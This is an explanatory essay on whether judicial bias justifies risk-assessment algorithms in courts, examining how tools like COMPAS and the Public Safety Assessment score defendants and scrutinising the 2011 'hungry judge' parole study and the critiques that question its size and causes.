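# Do Biased Judges Justify Algorithms? The Evidence Behind Risk Assessment in Courts and AI in Other High-Stakes Decisions

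## Risk scores in court and the argument from human error

Many courts and prison systems in the United States use statistical risk assessment tools, which turn facts about a person into a score for the chance of a future event, such as rearrest or a missed court date. The best known is COMPAS, which the private company Northpointe (now equivant) first developed in 1998. Officials consult these scores when they decide whether to jail a defendant before trial, what sentence to impose, and whether to release a prisoner early. Critics object that the scores can be wrong, secret or unfair to some groups. A common reply is that judges are no better because they tire, hold prejudices and misjudge strangers, so an algorithm should help or replace them. People also use this argument from human error to support AI in medicine, hiring and child protection. How well it applies in court depends on what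 a judge has to decide and what information the tool provides.

### Where a criminal case calls for a prediction

The judge's first decision, soon after prosecutors bring a charge, is whether to release the defendant before trial. In federal courts, under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2011), the judge may release the defendant on a promise to return, release them on conditions such as a curfew, hold certain defendants for up to ten days, or detain them until trial. Release is the default, and the judge may add only the least restrictive conditions that will "reasonably assure" that the defendant returns to court and other people stay safe. To detain a defendant until trial, the judge must find that no conditions would be enough. For some serious charges, the law presumes this unless the defendant rebuts it. The U.S. Code still contained the same test for detention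 in November 2026.

The decision whether to release a defendant before trial comes closer to a pure forecast than any other decision in a criminal case, because the defendant hasn't been convicted and the judge has nothing to punish. But the law sets no figure for how much risk is too much, so two judges could agree that a defendant has a 15 per cent chance of missing court and still disagree about what to do.

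Prediction is only part of sentencing. The U.S. Code's section on *Imposition of a sentence* requires federal judges to consider the seriousness of the offence and just punishment, deterrence, protection of the public from further crimes by the defendant, and the defendant's need for training or treatment. Of these, protecting the public most clearly requires predicting what the defendant will do. The punishment a burglary deserves does not depend on whether the burglar will commit another. Even so, *State v. Loomis* (2017), a Harvard Law Review comment, described risk scores as increasingly common in presentence reports, the background files judges read before sentencing.

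Parole is similar. New York's parole board must consider whether a prisoner will probably live within the law, whether release is compatible with the welfare of society, and whether release would make the crime seem so minor that it undermines respect for the law. The Appellate Division of the New York Supreme Court held in *Matter of Mohammed Karimzada v New York State Board of Parole* (2019) that only the first question concerns the probability of future events. The board can therefore accept that a prisoner is a low risk and still refuse release because of what he did.

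### How a tool produces a score

The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions before trial, is the easier one to follow because its publisher prints the whole calculation. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), lists nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record, with points for each. The points feed three separate predictions. Take an invented defendant aged 21, under arrest for a non-violent offence, who already has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction, and one missed court date in the past two years:

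| Fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One recent missed court date | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| What the judge sees | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no violence flag |

A 23-year-old with the same record would get 5 points toward the new-arrest score instead of 7, and the judge would see a 4. Anyone can check this by hand. Deciding what should happen to a defendant with a 4 and a 5 is a policy choice. In *How the PSA Works*, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research requires each locality to make that choice by drawing up its own matrix that matches scores to release conditions.

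The Movement Alliance Project, an advocacy group, found that 68 per cent of the 267 jurisdictions it counted used tools that combine the risks of missed court dates and rearrest into one score. The combined score doesn't show whether a person is likely to forget hearings, and so may need a reminder, or is likely to hurt someone, which is a different problem.

COMPAS works on the same principle with more inputs and far less openness. Staff fill it in from the criminal file and an interview. Critics have written of a 137-input formula, but equivant, in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, replied that most of those items measure needs, such as housing or drug treatment, and do not enter the risk score. The prediction itself uses much less. Northpointe's own manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), sets out the scale for violent reoffending as a weighted sum:

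score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × problems with work and education + w₅ × history of non-compliance

Each weight (w) reflects how strongly that item was associated in Northpointe's data with new offences against people. The minus signs mean that being older, or being first arrested later in life, lowers the score.

The software then ranks this raw number against a norm group, a large sample of other offenders, and reports the tenth into which it falls. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A person who scores 4 is rated riskier than about 30 per cent of the norm group and less risky than 60 per cent. The score alone does not give the probability of a new crime, so an 8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance. The score also depends on which norm group the agency chooses. The manual describes eight, divided by sex and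 by setting (prison or parole, jail, probation, or all of them together). The steps between scores are uneven. On the violence scale, the eighth tenth covers raw scores from −1.2 to −1.0, while the top tenth covers −0.6 to 1.9, so two people who both score 10 may be much further apart than a 7 and an 8.

A worked example in the manual shows how the weights can surprise a judge. A 51-year-old man has arrests for assault, domestic violence and a weapons offence, enough to put him in the top tenth for history of violence. But his first arrest came at 33 and he has a clean record of compliance, so his risk score for future violence is 3. Had he been 25, with a first arrest at 16, it would have been 8. Age accounts for most of the difference. That may be statistically sound, but few people would consider youth a reason for a harsher sentence.

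The data behind the scales are also limited. According to a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019), Northpointe built its pretrial release scale from data on 2,831 felony defendants in a study in Kent County, Michigan, all of whom had been released before trial. Northpointe had little choice, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court.

### What the judge may do with the score

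In principle, officials can depart from the score. Northpointe's manual tells staff to expect to disagree with the computed risk in about 10 per cent of cases, and to record why. New York's parole board must use the scores as a guide. If it denies release despite favourable scores, the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' section on *Parole release decision-making* requires it to name the scale it departed from and give an individual reason. It does not have to explain itself in this way when it grants release despite unfavourable scores.

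The leading American ruling concerns Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe, rated him a high risk on all three of its measures, and the trial judge mentioned the score when he ruled out probation. Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe treats the tool's weights as a trade secret. He could check the 21 answers about his record listed in the report, but not how the tool used them to calculate his scores.

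In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and limited how judges may use risk scores. Judges may consider a score when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, or set the terms of that supervision. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. This distinction looks hard to apply, since diverting someone from prison is a decision about whether they go there. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

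Some systems remove this freedom. *ШІ вирішуватиме, у яких умовах тримати ув’язнених* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, recounts an investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica into Louisiana's tool, which rated a blind 70-year-old prisoner in a wheelchair a moderate risk. He had no disciplinary record, but the rating automatically made him ineligible for parole.

### Five claims inside one argument

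The argument from human error usually arrives as a single move. Konstantin Chatziathanasiou, a legal scholar at Münster, quotes the economist Jennifer Doleac, who answers worries about biased algorithms with the observation that "Humans are biased" and that judges' rulings shift with hunger and football results. As Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, reconstructs the thought, even a flawed algorithm could hardly be worse than that. To get from there to a tool on the judge's desk, though, a defender needs all of the following:

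1. Judges err in some stated way.
2. The tool errs less on the same task.
3. Decisions improve when judges use the tool.
4. No simpler remedy would do as well.
5. The gain outweighs any new harm, and using the tool is legitimate.

Court records may be enough to show that judges err, but showing that a risk tool errs less requires comparing its forecasts with the judges' own, for the same people and by the same measure. Vendors and agencies tend to simply assert that the tool does better. The COMPAS manual cites research that statistical assessment beats human judgment, and InternetUA reports that Michigan's prison department expects new software to predict prisoners' violence about 30 per cent more accurately, without saying how the department arrived at the figure.

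Testing whether risk scores improve court decisions requires comparing rulings made with and without them. The argument for simpler remedies gets the least attention, perhaps because it is so mundane. If judges do rule differently late in a session, a court could schedule more breaks without forecasting anything.

The last claim is only partly empirical. Even if a score is accurate, it may be wrong for a state to use it against a person who cannot inspect it. Chatziathanasiou also points out that a tool can bring new risks without fixing the old problem. If Israeli legislators had given early-release decisions to an algorithm to correct a flaw that their judges did not have, they would have introduced those risks for no benefit.

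A tool can make fewer errors than a judge without improving her decisions. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, 20 of whom would miss court if released. She detains 30 people, including only 10 of those 20, so she jails 20 who would have come back and releases 10 who won't. A tool that also picked 30 would have caught 15 of the 20. When the judge sees the tool's scores, she takes those that match her view as confirmation and finds reasons to set aside the rest, such as an old conviction or a worrying charge. She detains the same 30 people, so her decisions are no more accurate than before.

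Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in between. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match it. The transcripts can't show whether the workers' judgments or the scores were more accurate, so the workers may have been right, but the scores could improve only the decisions they changed.

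Loomis's own case is awkward for those who defend risk scores as a remedy for human error. The trial judge later said that without COMPAS "the sentence would have been exactly the same", and the Wisconsin Supreme Court counted this in favour of the sentence. When a score has less influence on sentencing, its use in court is easier to defend, but it can also do less good. To correct judges, the tool must change some outcomes, and defendants have the most reason to complain in those cases.

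### Bias and noise

The claim that judges err can also refer to either bias or noise. Bias is error in one direction, as when judges detain too many people overall or too many from one group. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases, whether between judges or within one judge's decisions. Suppose two judges each see 100 comparable defendants, 60 of whom should be released. If one releases 40 and the other 80, the average is right, but a defendant's liberty depends heavily on which judge hears the case. If both release 40, their release rates match, but both are too harsh.

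Researchers can detect noise without knowing the right answer. They can give several judges the same file, or check whether rulings vary with legally irrelevant factors such as the time of day or the weather. To detect bias, they need a standard to compare rulings against, such as how many released people returned to court. A study that finds judges inconsistent therefore does not show that they are too harsh or too lenient, and it provides little evidence about whether a tool would be more accurate.

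Tools have an advantage on noise because the same answers always produce the same score, but people still have to enter the answers and read the result. A 2007 review for California's prison department, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court discusses, found no sound evidence that different evaluators using COMPAS rate people consistently, although a 2010 study for the same department concluded that the tool was reliable. In the New York parole case, the officials who reviewed the refusal misread two COMPAS scales as "high" when the report gave "medium", and the New York Supreme Court, Appellate Division, sent the case back for that reason.

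Consistent decisions can still be biased, and consistency can make matters worse by repeating the same bias in every case. This is roughly the worry behind the dispute that began when *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe rejects that analysis.

Arguments for AI in law now rely largely on one 2011 study to support the claim that judges err. In the study, Israeli judges almost stopped granting prisoners early release as a meal break approached. Scholars, policy papers and opinion pieces cite this "hungry judge" effect so often that Chatziathanasiou describes it as part of an "AI lore".

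## The hungry judge study and the case for algorithms built on it

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) addresses an old dispute among legal theorists and does not mention algorithms. Formalists hold that judges apply legal reasons to the facts more or less mechanically. Realists reply that psychology, politics and circumstance also affect rulings, a view often caricatured as the belief that justice is "what the judge ate for breakfast". The researchers tested this caricature on parole hearings in Israel.

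### Fifty days at two parole boards

The study covered 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges had an average of 22.5 years' experience and presided over two parole boards, which served four major prisons and handled about 40 per cent of Israel's parole requests. A criminologist and a social worker advised each judge. In about 78 per cent of the cases, the prisoner wanted parole. In the rest, a prisoner or parolee wanted different terms, such as a move to another prison or the removal of a tracking device.

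A judge decided between 14 and 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each. Two meal breaks split the day into three sessions. The first break, for a sandwich and fruit, began at around ten o'clock and lasted 38 minutes on average. Lunch began between 12:46 and 2:10 and lasted 57 minutes on average. The judge chose when to take each break, typically after about eight cases in the first session and eleven in the second.

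Danziger and colleagues classed rulings as favourable or unfavourable. They counted a ruling as unfavourable if the judge refused the request or put it off for review, which on average took place about a month later. These deferrals made up 48.4 per cent of the unfavourable group, so out of every 100 rulings, roughly 36 were favourable, 33 were final refusals and 31 were deferrals. They reasoned, correctly, that a prisoner who has to wait stays where he is in the meantime. But many of the people whom later retellings describe as denied parole were due back before the board within weeks. The researchers also left out about five cases a day in which the prosecutor and the defence had already reached an agreement, because the judge approved every one.

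### From 65 per cent to almost nothing

At the start of a session, the judges ruled for the prisoner about 65 per cent of the time. The rate fell towards zero as the session went on, then returned to about 65 per cent after the break. All eight judges ruled for prisoners more often at the start of a session than at the end. The gap also appeared among prisoners with similar records. Among men with a rehabilitation programme and no earlier prison terms, 52 to 63 per cent of those heard in the first three cases of a session won their requests, depending on how long they had served. In the last three cases, the figure was 9 to 27 per cent.

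The "nearly zero" figure depends on how much of each session is counted. Few sessions ran long enough to fill the last places in the queue, so the study's graph covers only the first 95 per cent of cases in each session. According to the supplement, the fall is about 45 percentage points instead of 65 if only the first 80 per cent are counted, but the abstract gives only the larger number.

Weaker cases might simply have come up later, so the authors used logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how several factors together affect the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. In outline, their main model is:

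log odds of a favourable ruling = the judge's usual leniency − 0.078 × (the case's number in the day) + a bonus for coming 1st, 2nd or 3rd in the session + effects of the session, offence, earlier prison terms, months served, rehabilitation programme, sex and ethnicity

The second term means that each further case in the day lowers the odds by about 7.5 per cent. The bonuses come on top of that. Converted from the published coefficients, they multiply the odds by these amounts, compared with later cases in the same session:

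| Place in session | Before the snack | Between snack and lunch | After lunch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 2.3 | 2.9 | 17.7 |
| 2nd | 3.9 | 1.3* | 2.4 |
| 3rd | 1.5* | 2.1 | 0.7* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

If a late case has a 10 per cent chance of success, multiplying its odds by 2.3 raises the chance to about 20 per cent, and multiplying them by 17.7 raises it to about 66 per cent. Six of the nine early positions had a clear advantage, and the first case after lunch had by far the largest.

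Each earlier prison term also cut the odds of a favourable ruling by about a fifth. A rehabilitation programme multiplied the odds nearly twelvefold, although 98 per cent of the prisoners had one. The seriousness of the crime, time served, sex and ethnicity made no clear difference.

The authors also considered whether judges have a daily quota of favourable rulings in mind and turn strict once they have filled it. In that case, a run of favourable rulings should make the next one less likely, but the authors found the opposite. The results also held when they left out each judge in turn and when they looked only at parole requests.

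### Why the authors thought the queue was arbitrary

A regression can adjust only for what the researchers recorded. If someone had been placing weak cases late in the session for a reason not in the file, the judges might have been responding to the cases rather than to the time since their last break. Danziger and colleagues gave several reasons to rule this out.

The judge decided when to take a break, but she learned the details of a case only when the prisoner and his lawyer came in, so she could not stop early to avoid a particular case. The seriousness of the case she had just decided did not predict a break either. The queue followed the order in which the lawyers arrived. They waited in a room from which they couldn't see the hearings and left by a different door, so they had no way to learn that the places after a break were better.

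In a survey for the study, none of 23 lawyers named a case's place in the queue as an influence on parole rulings. Of 16 parole board members, 15 thought the order made no difference, and one thought a prisoner's chances rose during a session. The first three and last three prisoners in a session had similar records, averaging 1.91 and 1.95 previous prison terms. The first three had committed slightly more serious crimes, which should have made the early rulings harsher.

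The surveys are good evidence that lawyers were not competing for the best places, but weaker evidence that cases were heard in random order, because an administrative habit could sort the cases without anyone thinking of it as a strategy.

### What they did not measure

Danziger and colleagues did not measure the judges' hunger or mood. The judges ate at every break, so the study could not separate the effect of food from that of rest. Their explanation was mental depletion, the idea that each decision uses up some of a limited supply of mental energy, so people drift towards the easiest option. For a parole judge, that would be keeping the prisoner in prison.

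The evidence for depletion was indirect. Favourable rulings averaged 7.4 minutes and 90 written words, against 5.2 minutes and 47 words for unfavourable ones, so saying no looked easier. When the researchers put both the minutes worked and the number of cases decided into one model, only the number of cases still mattered. This hints that making decisions is what tires judges, but the two measures rise together so closely that the researchers advised caution. Andreas Glöckner (2016), a psychologist who disputes the size of the effect, acknowledges that they only "cautiously speculate" about depletion.

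They also had no data on what released prisoners went on to do, so the study can't show which rulings were mistakes.

"Extraneous factors in judicial decisions" is less careful at the end, where it suggests that the breakfast caricature might suit "human decisionmaking in general". The researchers expected similar shortcuts in medicine, finance and university admissions, none of which they had studied.

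### How the finding spread

The press covered the study at once. In April 2011, *Nature* published Corbyn's news story *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice*, which *Scientific American* republished. In it, Levav said that the team could not be certain of a causal link but that the data were "extremely suggestive of one". David Schkade, who studies judges' decisions, told Corbyn the effect would be enormously important even at half the size. Jeffrey Rachlinski of Cornell Law School thought the result too neat to be plausible and suspected that the judges had ordered their cases without the researchers realising it. Levav answered that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed the order was arbitrary.

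Columbia Business School, where Levav worked, put out its own press release, *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011), and in August *The New York Times* ran a long article on decision fatigue.

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, probably did more than anyone to make the study famous. He presented it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, published in 2011, the same year as the study. He had also been its editor at the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which at the time let authors arrange an editor in advance, and the authors thank him for his comments. Chatziathanasiou points out that legal scholars, who seldom have the training to judge a statistical result, reasonably look to the reputation of the journal and the standing of whoever endorses the work. Here the two were not independent, so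 a reader impressed by both was partly counting Kahneman's opinion twice.

Google Scholar counted 1,415 citations of the paper by Danziger and colleagues in October 2021. Scopus, which counts more narrowly, listed 1,012 in July 2026. Chatziathanasiou reports that far-right politicians in Germany cited the hungry judge effect when they called for a "diet" in court funding and for harsher sentences.

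### "Algorithms do not tire"

Jennifer Doleac's remark that humans are biased too comes from her essay *Let Computers Be the Judge* (2017), an early and clear example of how the study entered the debate about risk scores. In the passage Chatziathanasiou quotes, she writes that judges' decisions are "far less favorable just before lunch". She doesn't deny that algorithms can be biased, but she objects that critics compare them with a perfect judge instead of with real judges.

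In *Erasing the Bias Against Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Future Criminality*, Bagaric, Hunter and Stobbs (2020) argue that a computer has no unconscious bias, is unaffected by anything outside its program and can run endlessly without performing worse. They add that any bias that does get in, through bad data or a badly chosen variable, is easier to find and remove than a person's. They call human decision-making "notoriously susceptible to fatigue depletion", and their main evidence is the study by Danziger and colleagues. They repeat in a footnote that study's reasons for thinking the order of cases was arbitrary, but leave out the objections that had been in print since 2011. They also write that a judge who has to make many high-stakes decisions quickly almost always becomes less rational. The Israeli data can't show this, because nobody knows which rulings were wrong.

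Bagaric and colleagues use fatigue as a supporting argument. They mainly argue that judges predict reoffending barely better than a coin toss and that good algorithms do much better, which would matter just as much if judges never got tired. They also want a different kind of tool from COMPAS, one developed by public institutions. If a private company develops the algorithm, they insist that the government buy all legal and commercial interests in it so that the government can make its workings public.

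They would begin with algorithms as optional aids, which judges could ignore without giving reasons, and later require judges to follow the recommendation unless they explain why not. This plan fits awkwardly with the study they cite. An optional aid still leaves the decision to the tired judge. The later requirement would make the algorithm's recommendation the default, and if Danziger and colleagues are right about depletion, tired judges would be the least likely to question it. That might improve decisions if the algorithm is accurate, but it would weaken human review late in a session, when judges are already at their worst.

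Policy reports cited the finding too. Chatziathanasiou lists a 2017 report for Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, a 2018 report on AI and human rights, and a 2019 report on the New Zealand government's use of AI. He also cites a 2018 working paper for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and an article by the legal scholar Jasper Ulenaers in connection with the more modest idea that AI could help judges notice and counteract their own biases. A court could try this without scoring defendants, since Danziger and colleagues found their pattern with little more than a list of rulings and the times they were made.

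The details changed as writers retold the study. A columnist for the legal news site Above the Law wrote in *AI Judges, Federal Reserve Droids* (2023) that hungrier judges tend to impose harsher sentences, but the Israeli judges were not sentencing anyone, and nobody knows how hungry they were. The columnist acknowledged that early research may have overstated the effect but still concluded that computers have the advantage because they "don't get hungry".

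The same line appeared in November 2026 in a speech for the motion "This house would rather be judged by a robot" at a London media law conference. Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026), an edited text of the speech, credits it to the AI model Claude, "as told to" the lawyer Zoe McCallum, and warns that the views are not necessarily those of either author. The speech cites a "famous parole-board study" and adds, "An AI judge does not get hungry." An endnote concedes that others contest the finding. The rest of the case for AI judges is about consistency, credibility, transparency and the Crown Court's backlog of 80,000 cases, so the hunger line is mostly a joke. But the speech begins by saying that judges grant parole far more often straight after lunch, and ends by warning that a human judge will deliver justice "worse after lunch". Both can be true only if the extra releases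 were mistakes, and nothing in the study supports that.

The education writer Stephen Downes extended the argument the next day in *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026). He wrote that it applies to any kind of evaluation, including careers and academic work, and that even a slight test would show humans to be far more biased than AI. But he thought the speech failed to explain why being judged by a machine feels wrong. He thought the reason was that people sense far more about one another's circumstances than they can put into words, and that AI systems are still "toys" in comparison.

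Others now argue for AI in court without mentioning tired or hungry judges. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, expects courts to adopt it because it can already draft rulings quickly and competently, while judges have too many cases. That argument does not depend on the 2011 finding being true.

### A flawed tool against an arbitrary judge

The argument from hungry judges can appeal even to people who doubt that COMPAS is accurate or fair. Yale Scientific reports that a researcher named Lin accepts that algorithms have shortcomings but thinks even imperfect ones could make an arbitrary system somewhat more objective, as long as judges use them only to assess risk and still weigh other factors themselves.

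If the time of day alone decided who got parole, any tool that predicted reoffending better than chance would on average make better choices than the board. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 prisoners would stay out of trouble if released and 40 would reoffend. A board that released 36 prisoners, the proportion in the Israeli data, purely according to the hour would on average free about 22 of the 60 and 14 of the 40. A mediocre tool that also chose 36 might free 26 of the 60 and 10 of the 40.

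The mathematician Cathy O'Neil gives another reason to prefer the flawed tool in *The one great thing about unfair algorithms* (2016), a post on her blog mathbabe. She argues that an algorithm's unfairness can at least be measured. She contrasts this with a company that bought up defaulted mortgages, sued 210 homeowners and won about half the cases, in effect betting that it would happen to get some favorable judges.

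Her point has some merit, but researchers can measure judges' unfairness too, as Danziger and colleagues did from ordinary records. Getting judges to act on the result may be harder, since almost every board member the researchers surveyed believed there was no pattern. A programmer, by contrast, can correct a formula for every future case at once.

The premise that judges are arbitrary is much weaker. Even in the Israeli data, earlier prison terms and rehabilitation programmes affected the rulings after adjustment for the order of cases, so the rulings were not random. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees with a handful of cues can accurately reproduce judges' bail decisions, which suggests that judges rely on rules of thumb. Those rules may be poor, but a tool that outperforms random decisions will not necessarily outperform a judge who follows them.

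The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much fatigue affects judges' rulings. If fatigue took a prisoner's chances from 65 per cent to almost zero, rulings late in a session would have very little to do with the prisoner, and even a weak tool could do better. A weak tool would not have this advantage if fatigue accounted for only a few percentage points. Critics, the first of them within the year, disputed the size of the effect and whether the order of cases was random. Danziger and colleagues replied that their results held.

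## The critics' case that the finding is overstated

Later in 2011, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a letter by Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard about the study. They had reanalysed the original data, collected 227 further decisions and interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including a panel judge. They concluded that the order of the cases was not random. If they are right, the study's conclusion is in serious doubt, because it depends on the early and late cases being otherwise alike.

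### Prisoners without lawyers

According to the interviews, a panel tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and started on another prison afterwards. Within each session, prisoners without lawyers usually came last. In Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's data, these prisoners made up about a third of the cases and won 15 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for prisoners with lawyers. This order would produce the famous pattern without any fatigue, because success rates would fall towards the end of each session and rise after the break, when represented prisoners from the next prison came up.

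Danziger and colleagues had said that cases were heard in the order the lawyers arrived, which leaves it unclear when a prisoner without a lawyer would be heard.

Still, lawyers alone can't account for the size of the fall. On the letter's figures, if every represented prisoner came before every unrepresented one, the success rate would drop from 35 to 15 per cent during a session. That is 20 percentage points, compared with a published fall of about 65. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their best cases first and their weakest last, which would make the fall steeper, but they gave no figures for this.

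Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also objected to how the study treated deferrals. Almost half of the rulings it counted as unfavourable only postponed the case, and the decline was milder when they excluded these. Excluding them isn't obviously right. A panel might postpone a case for reasons unrelated to tiredness, such as a missing report, but a tired judge might also postpone one to avoid a hard decision, and excluding those deferrals would remove evidence of fatigue.

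Danziger and colleagues replied in the same issue and stood by their conclusions. They denied that case order depended on the prison, but Chatziathanasiou points out that they had data on the prison of origin for only five of the fifty days. They also argued that one lawyer seldom represented several prisoners, so lawyers' choices about order could not have affected the result. They added legal representation to their regression and reported that case order and the meal break still predicted the rulings.

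They did not report how large the effect of case order was after this adjustment. An effect can shrink a lot and remain statistically significant, so the reply is good evidence that representation doesn't explain everything, but it doesn't show how much representation does explain. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, thinks it unlikely that the effect kept its full size. He adds that adjusting for something measured in rough categories, such as the severity of an offence, may not remove its whole influence. The same could be true of recording only whether someone had a lawyer, since this treats a lawyer who prepared the case for weeks the same as one who met the client that morning.

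Some evidence supports the original study. In *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) used the 2011 data, which they obtained from Levav, and found only weak links between a case's recorded features and when the judge heard it. But their model, which included features such as the offence, earlier prison terms and months served, left out whether the prisoner had a lawyer. They also say that they can't test directly whether the order of cases was random.

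### A judge who never tires

Even a perfectly random queue could produce a fall in favourable rulings if judges managed their time. Glöckner couldn't check this in the Israeli records, because the people who had given Danziger and colleagues access did not allow them to share the data. Instead, he simulated a judge who makes no errors and never gets tired or hungry, and looked at the pattern her rulings would leave. His simulation works like this:

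1. Create 10,000 cases in random order. In 36 per cent of them the right ruling is favourable, as in the Israeli data.
2. Give each case a length. Favourable cases take 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21, the averages in the 2011 study, with random variation around them.
3. Let the judge work through the queue in sessions of up to 60 minutes. If the next case would take her past the limit, she takes her break, and that case opens the next session.
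4. Work out the share of favourable rulings at each ordinal position, meaning the case's place in the queue since the last break.

This judge rules purely on the merits, yet the share of favourable rulings falls steeply as the session goes on. This happens through selective dropout, because favourable cases take longer and are less likely to fit into the remaining time. With 15 minutes left, nearly every case fits, so the judge hears the usual mixture. With five minutes left, only 12 per cent of favourable cases still fit, against 46 per cent of unfavourable ones. Of 100 possible next cases, 36 are favourable, of which about 4 fit, and 64 are unfavourable, of which about 29 fit. Any case the judge hears at that point therefore has about a 13 per cent chance of being favourable.

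The time limit also explains why the first case after a break is more likely than average to be favourable. A case that would overrun the limit goes to the front of the next session, and long cases are more likely to overrun than short ones. In a typical 100 cases, the 36 favourable ones take about 265 minutes in total and the 64 unfavourable ones about 333. The postponed case is therefore favourable about 44 per cent of the time. In the simulation, about 45 per cent of the first cases in a session were favourable.

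How far the share falls depends heavily on how much case lengths vary. In this version, their standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is two minutes, compared with about five in the real hearings. Glöckner chose the smaller figure to avoid generating many cases with negative lengths. He also ran the simulation with a skewed curve, in which most cases are short and a few are very long. The table shows the chance that a case is favourable if it still fits, calculated from the parameters he gives for each version.

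| Minutes left in the session | Lengths close to the average | Skewed lengths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 36% | 34% |
| 8 | 28% | 30% |
| 5 | 13% | 28% |
| 3 | 6% | 26% |

Favourable rulings become less likely over a session with both curves, as Glöckner reports. But with the skewed lengths, which look more like those of real hearings, the chance of a favourable ruling stays above 25 per cent however little time is left, because many favourable cases are short too. An untiring judge's rate of favourable rulings would then fall from about 44 per cent at the start of a session to somewhere above 25 at the end. This fall of less than 20 points is much smaller than the one in the simulation's best-known version.

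The way Danziger and colleagues trimmed their data could make the fall in favourable rulings look steeper. They left the last 5 per cent of each session out of their graph, and when Glöckner trimmed his simulated sessions, the fall grew. A long case is more likely to use up the remaining time, so it is more likely to be the last in its session and to be trimmed. Long cases more often end in favourable rulings, so trimming leaves too few favourable rulings in the data.

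This objection is fair for the graph but weaker for the regressions. Daljord and colleagues ran their regressions on all 1,112 rulings and still found a steep decline with case order, so trimming can't be the main cause of the decline.

#### Whether the judge can see what is coming

All of this assumes that the judge can roughly tell how long the next case will take. Glöckner also simulated a judge who can't, and who stops after the case that takes her past the limit. Her rulings showed no fall without trimming, but they showed a fall of roughly 15 points with trimming and a slight tendency for similar rulings to follow one another.

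The argument therefore depends on whether the Israeli judges could foresee how long a case would take. According to Danziger and colleagues, the judges learned the details of a case only when the prisoner and lawyer came in. Glöckner answers that a judge might still be able to estimate the time, without guessing the outcome, from the thickness of the file, the kind of request or a hint from a clerk. He admits that foresight is still a fairly strong assumption. His explanation is also in some tension with the one in the 2011 letter. If a panel took its break after finishing the cases from one prison, time alone did not determine when the session ended.

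Time management does not explain other features of the data. The real sessions began at about 65 per cent, 20 points higher than the simulated ones. The first session of the day also began that high, which Glöckner finds hard to explain because a judge would seldom put a long case off to another day and another panel. He suggests that lawyers might have been especially likely to attend the first case of the day, but he has no data on this. He estimates that time management and selective dropout could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points, and leaves open whether a sorted queue, fatigue or both account for the rest.

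### An effect as large as the height gap between men and women

The size of the fall is itself a reason for suspicion. Psychologists often express the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Parole rulings are either favourable or not, so Glöckner first compares the odds at the start and end of a session and then converts the result:

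odds at the start = 0.65 ÷ 0.35 = 1.86

odds at the end = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053

odds ratio = 1.86 ÷ 0.053 ≈ 35

*d* = ln(35) ÷ 1.81 ≈ 1.96

His 5 per cent figure is for the last ruling in a session. If the rate were exactly zero, the odds ratio would be infinite.

Glöckner compares this with laboratory studies of mental depletion, the mechanism that Danziger and colleagues proposed. One analysis of many such studies, corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, put the effect between −0.10 and 0.25. A joint replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants found 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In parole rulings, an effect of 0.25 would lower a prisoner's chances from 65 per cent to about 54, and an effect of 0.04 would lower them to about 63. Glöckner allows that a day of real hearings might be more exhausting than a laboratory task. He also notes that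 effects are on average about twice as large in first reports as in later replications.

Daniël Lakens, an experimental psychologist at Eindhoven University of Technology, goes further in an essay that Nautilus reprinted from his blog. He thinks psychologists should neither teach nor cite the finding. A *d* of 2 is about the difference in height between 21-year-old men and women in the Netherlands, roughly 13 centimetres, which means about 98 in 100 men are taller than the average woman. If hunger affected people's minds this strongly, Lakens argues, "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45 a.m."

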